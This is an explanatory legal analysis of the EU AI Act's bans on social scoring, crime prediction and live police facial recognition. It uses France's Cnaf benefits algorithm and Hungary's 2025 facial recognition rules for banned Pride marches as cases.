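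The French family benefits agency, Cnaf, has used an algorithm to select people for checks since 2010, according to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, reports that the algorithm calculates more than 13 million scores a month from the data of more than 32 million people. The group and 14 other organisations challenged the system in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and ten more had joined by January 2026. They object that low income, unemployment and disability benefits all raise a person's score, and they say an opinion from the French ombudsperson confirms that the system discriminates.

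Cnaf denies that it discriminates directly. In the minutes of its ethics committee, Cnaf (2025) says it excluded sensitive variables such as gender and nationality from the start. It also says the model looks for overpayments rather than underpayments because about 90% of underpayments are eventually corrected, compared with 40% of overpayments. In January 2026 the agency introduced a new model and published its source code.

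The claimants rely on data protection and non-discrimination law. According to La Quadrature du Net's reply brief, the decision they contest dates from September 2024. Article 5 did not yet apply then, so the court need not decide whether the score is a prohibited practice.

If the model counts as an AI system, it meets most of the conditions in point (c), because it evaluates people and exposes them to extra checks. Income and benefit records are plainly related to the payment of benefits, so the dispute would be about whether the checks are justified. A working group of the ethics committee wanted Cnaf to explain that it checks people more if it also supports them more (Cnaf, 2025). But Genicot observes that the proportionality test refers only to social behaviour, for which a person can be held responsible, and receiving a disability allowance is hardly that. A court could conclude that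 extra checks on this ground are unjustified, or that this part of the ban does not apply.

### How much the ban changes

One criticism of point (c) is that it leaves welfare scoring largely untouched. Nearly every agency can name a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud, and the words "unjustified or disproportionate" leave it plenty of room to defend its scoring. The Guidelines also suggest that a score is more likely to be lawful if national legislation specifies the relevant data, which gives governments influence over what counts as relevant. New systems are still appearing. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l'IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d'emploi* (2026) reported that the French employment agency had used 7,000 files to test an algorithm for targeting checks and could extend it to more than six million jobseekers.

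The usual objection to a wider ban is that it would also prohibit legitimate checks. Nicolas Grivel, who heads the French benefits agency, told its ethics committee that benefits depend on what claimants declare, which leads to errors and fraud (Cnaf, 2025). Without a score, an agency would have to rely more on random checks and tip-offs, and would probably inspect more people whose claims were correct. This is a good argument for letting agencies select files to check, but it does not justify every variable they might use.

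Genicot thinks the ban is stronger than it looks. The GDPR allows automated decisions if a law authorises them, a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents. Point (c) has no such exceptions, so a parliament cannot legalise a disproportionate AI score by passing a law. Genicot sent a draft of his article to the AI Office, and the Guidelines reproduce some of its statements, so the article is not independent support for them. He concedes that his broad reading depends on the courts. The ban will probably have the most effect on irrelevant data, which an agency can remove without giving up scoring.

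### Predicting crime

Point (d) bans AI systems that assess or predict someone's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. Recital 42 says authorities should judge people by their actual behaviour. The European Commission gives the example of a police system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. For example, police who know that two suspects have discussed buying arms on the dark web may use AI to help investigate a possible robbery. Predictions about places are also legal, but a system that profiles someone using the crime rate in their neighbourhood can break the ban.

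The dispute over the crime prediction ban is about the word "solely". If any additional fact were enough to avoid the ban, police could get around it by adding a token variable. The Guidelines therefore require the additional elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful", which authorities and courts will have to assess case by case. Past offences can be such an element, so a tool that uses them to help officials decide on a prisoner's early release may be legal.

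A tool can pass this test and still be unreliable. The Guidelines cite OxRec, which the Dutch probation service used to predict reoffending, as an example of the opportunities that crime prediction offers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data. The probation service had used OxRec about 44,000 times a year, and the justice ministry told the service to adjust the tool or stop using it. Point (d) sets no standard of accuracy, which the Act leaves to its postponed rules for high-risk systems.

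## Live biometric identification by police

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with three exceptions. In practice, the ban mostly covers live facial recognition, in which cameras scan everyone who walks past and software compares each face with a watchlist.

### What the ban covers and leaves out

The ban's scope depends on three definitions, which Osborne Clarke reproduces. A system works in real time if it captures, compares and identifies faces without significant delay. Short delays still count as real time, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a minute before running the search. A publicly accessible space is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, such as a football stadium, even if it is privately owned or charges for entry. Law enforcement means preventing, investigating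 or prosecuting crime, including work a private company does on behalf of the police.

Selling the software to police forces stays legal, and the ban doesn't apply to private users. A supermarket that scans its customers for known shoplifters has to comply with Article 9 of the GDPR, which forbids using biometric data to identify people unless they explicitly consent or another exception applies.

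The ban also does not cover identification from recordings. If police film a demonstration and run the footage through the same software a week later, the Act classes the system as high-risk but does not ban it. Article 26 will require police to request authorisation for most such searches within 48 hours and will forbid untargeted ones. These rules, too, apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, the limits come from national law and the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police handle personal data.

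### The three exceptions

Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

1. Searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons.
2. Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.
3. Finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence in Annex II to the Act, if national law punishes the offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

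Annex II lists 16 offences, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime, but not ordinary theft. According to the European Commission's *Recital 33* page, lawmakers started from the 32 offences listed in the 2002 EU decision that created the European arrest warrant. The four-year threshold refers to the maximum sentence the law allows, so the exception can cover a suspect who would probably get six months. National law sets that maximum, so the same conduct may qualify in one country but not another.

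The second exception is looser for terrorism than for other dangers, because a terrorist threat need only be foreseeable. A government whose terror alert is always high could argue that every large event meets this test. It would still have to show that live identification was strictly necessary at that place and time.

### The safeguards

If someone has abducted a girl and the police expect the kidnapper to take her through a city's main railway station, the first exception covers using live biometric identification to search for her there. Whether the police may switch the system on depends on paragraphs 2 to 7 of Article 5.

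The country must already have a law that allows police to use live biometric identification. Under paragraph 5, the law can permit all three exceptions or only some of them, and it must say how the police request authorisation and who supervises them. The government must notify the Commission within 30 days of adopting the law. Member states may pass stricter rules than the Act's.

Article 5(2) requires the police to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database before using it, although in urgent cases they can register it afterwards. They must weigh the harm that could result from not using the system against the consequences for everyone the cameras scan. They may use it only to confirm the identity of the people they are looking for, so they can't also check the crowd for unpaid fines.

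Article 5(3) requires a judge, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, to authorise each use in advance. They can authorise it only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate, and that the police have limited its duration, area and targets to what is strictly necessary. In an emergency the police can start immediately but must request authorisation within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. A search could be over in an afternoon, so in the most urgent cases the decision may come after the cameras have scanned everyone.

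No decision with an adverse legal effect on a person, such as an arrest, may be based on a match alone. Under paragraph 4, the police must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. These authorities report to the Commission every year, including how many requests for authorisation were granted or refused. The Commission publishes an annual report based on aggregated figures, which can show how often judges refuse requests but not whether a particular operation was justified.

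### The fight between Parliament and the Council

The Commission's 2021 proposal already banned live identification by police, with three exceptions. The exception for suspects was wider than it is now, because it covered all 32 offences and required a maximum sentence of only three years. In June 2021, Joint Opinion 5/2021 from the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces in any context, including recognition by gait and voice.

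The Council's position of December 2022 widened the exceptions to cover threats to critical infrastructure and other offences that carry at least five years in prison. Parliament instead voted in June 2023 for a full ban on live identification in public spaces. It rejected an amendment from the centre-right European People's Party that would have restored exceptions for cases such as missing children and terrorist attacks.

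The best argument for the governments' position is that live identification is most useful when a delay would do the most harm. Police with a photograph of an abducted child can't watch every camera in a city, and searching the recordings the next day may be too late. Judges already supervise intrusive powers such as phone tapping, and could supervise this one.

Supporters of a full ban can reply that a phone tap targets one line, whereas facial recognition has to scan everyone in view to find one person. They can also argue that an exception requires the same cameras and software as mass surveillance, so once a city has installed them, a later government only needs to change the law to start mass surveillance. Recital 32 accepts part of this argument, stating that live identification can make people feel constantly watched and deter them from demonstrating.

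By November 2023, Parliament was seriously considering allowing limited police use in exchange for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. It made such a trade in the December deal, giving up its full ban but securing bans on face scraping and some biometric categorisation. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* reported that police would need court approval and could use the technology only for a strictly defined list of crimes.

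For identifying suspects, the final text covers half as many offences as the Commission's proposal and raises the threshold to four years. Its provision for searches is wider, covering missing persons of any age, whereas the proposal mentioned missing children.

### How many alerts are false

Live identification can produce mostly false alerts even when its error rate sounds low. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 passers-by, of whom 10 are on the watchlist. The system detects 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It then produces:

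- 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alerts
- 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100 false alerts

Only about one alert in twelve is correct, because the crowd contains so few wanted people that even a small error rate among everyone else produces more false alerts than correct ones.

Current systems can produce far fewer false alarms than the one in the example. The UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the software used by London's Metropolitan Police and reported in 2023 that it detected 89% of the people on the watchlist, close to the rate in the example. It would raise about 17 false alerts per 100,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and about 2 with a watchlist of 1,000. The force itself reported ten false alerts among more than three million faces, and 962 arrests, in the year to September 2025. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people, which is too small a sample to measure bias but a reason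 to keep checking for it.

These results weaken the objection that live identification mostly bothers innocent people, but they do not show that it is strictly necessary, which depends on whether the police could have found the person by less intrusive means. A hundred brief identity checks might be justified to find an abducted child but not to find a burglar. Even a system that made no mistakes would scan 99,990 people whom nobody was looking for. The London arrests are also an imperfect guide to what EU police could achieve, because the force's watchlists include people wanted for offences that Annex II does not cover.

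### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, banned assemblies that display or promote homosexuality or gender reassignment, citing child protection. The main target was Budapest Pride. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Bans LGBT Pride Events* (2025), the law allowed police to use facial recognition to identify organisers and participants, who faced fines of up to €500.

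The same package extended facial recognition well beyond Pride. Police could previously use it for infractions (offences less serious than crimes) only if they were punishable by detention. They may now use it for any infraction, including jaywalking, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*. The changes took effect on 15 April 2025, about ten weeks after Article 5 began to apply.

Lawyers and campaigners from four rights groups argue against the Hungarian law in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, 2025). They explain that police can send a still image, such as one from their footage of a demonstration, to a system run by the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences. The system compares the face with a register built from identity cards, passports, driving licences and other official records.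 It returns the five closest matches, and the police decide which, if any, is the suspect.

Whether this breaches point (h) depends mainly on whether it happens in real time. Under the Guidelines, identification counts as real-time unless the delay is so long that the person has probably left the scene. Simon and colleagues argue that the police could identify marchers within moments, because officers can connect directly to the Institute's system and open infraction proceedings on the spot. They based this on their reading of Hungarian legislation and filed a freedom of information request to confirm it.

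Hungary could also argue that taking part in a banned march is not a criminal offence, so fining people for it is not law enforcement. Simon and colleagues reply that the Court of Justice looks at the nature of an offence and its penalty as well as its label. Otherwise a government could escape the ban by relabelling crimes as infractions. If both of their arguments are right, the Hungarian law breaches the ban, because none of the three exceptions covers people who face a fine for marching.

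János Bóka, then Hungary's minister for EU affairs, denied that the country had a "Pride ban". The Commission said it would examine the plans to use facial recognition. A spokesperson said their legality under the AI Act would depend on whether the police used real-time or retrospective recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. But Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, told Euronews (2025) that the plans would violate it.

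Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 with an estimated 200,000 to 300,000 people. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by the civil liberties organisation ECNL, reports that people saw facial recognition vans there and at the Pride march in Pécs. The vans make live use more plausible, but they do not show how the police processed the images. If the police only searched recordings afterwards, point (h) would not apply, though human rights law still would. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, the European Court of Human Rights found that using facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester violated the right to private life.

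Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán in April 2026, and nine days later the Court of Justice ruled that the 2021 child protection law, the basis for the ban on Pride, violated EU law. In June, prosecutors dropped their charges against the organisers of both marches (Wahl, 2026, *Hungary*). The police did not ban the 2026 march in Budapest.

The legislation has changed more slowly. According to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026), six organisations asked the new government in June to repeal the assembly ban and restore the old limits on facial recognition. Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) reported that in October parliament removed the restrictions on depicting homosexuality from the child protection law. Police had used those restrictions to ban Pride.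 But the facial recognition rules are in a separate act, and unless parliament amends that too, police can still use the technology for any infraction.

### Whether the exceptions undo the ban

One criticism of point (h) is that its exceptions legalise the practice it is meant to ban. A government that never allowed live facial recognition now has a ready-made list of purposes for which EU law permits it. An intelligence service can also use the same cameras without any of Article 5's safeguards if its purpose is exclusively national security, which outsiders will rarely be able to check.

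Article 5 does not itself authorise any police force to use live identification. Under recital 37, such use is possible only where a member state has expressly provided for it in national law, so the ban has no exceptions in countries without such a law. A force that has continued to try out live facial recognition under its general powers since 2 February 2025 has therefore been acting unlawfully, unless its country has passed a law that meets the conditions in Article 5.

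It is hard to establish which countries have passed such laws, because governments must notify the Commission of them but Article 5 does not oblige the Commission to publish the notifications. Since each country makes its own choice, the same search can be legal in one country and illegal in its neighbour. An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, criticises the rules for their lack of harmonisation and clarity. Recitals 40 and 41 largely exempt Ireland and Denmark from point (h) and its safeguards because of their opt-outs from EU cooperation on policing and criminal justice.

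The reply is legally stronger than the criticism, since police had fewer EU rules to follow before the Act. The Act is weaker on enforcement. Hungary's 2025 law contains no technical or procedural safeguards for police use of facial recognition, according to Simon and colleagues. More than 40 organisations signed an open letter asking the Commission to investigate it, but a year after the law was adopted, ECNL reported that the use of facial recognition in Hungary "remains unchallenged".
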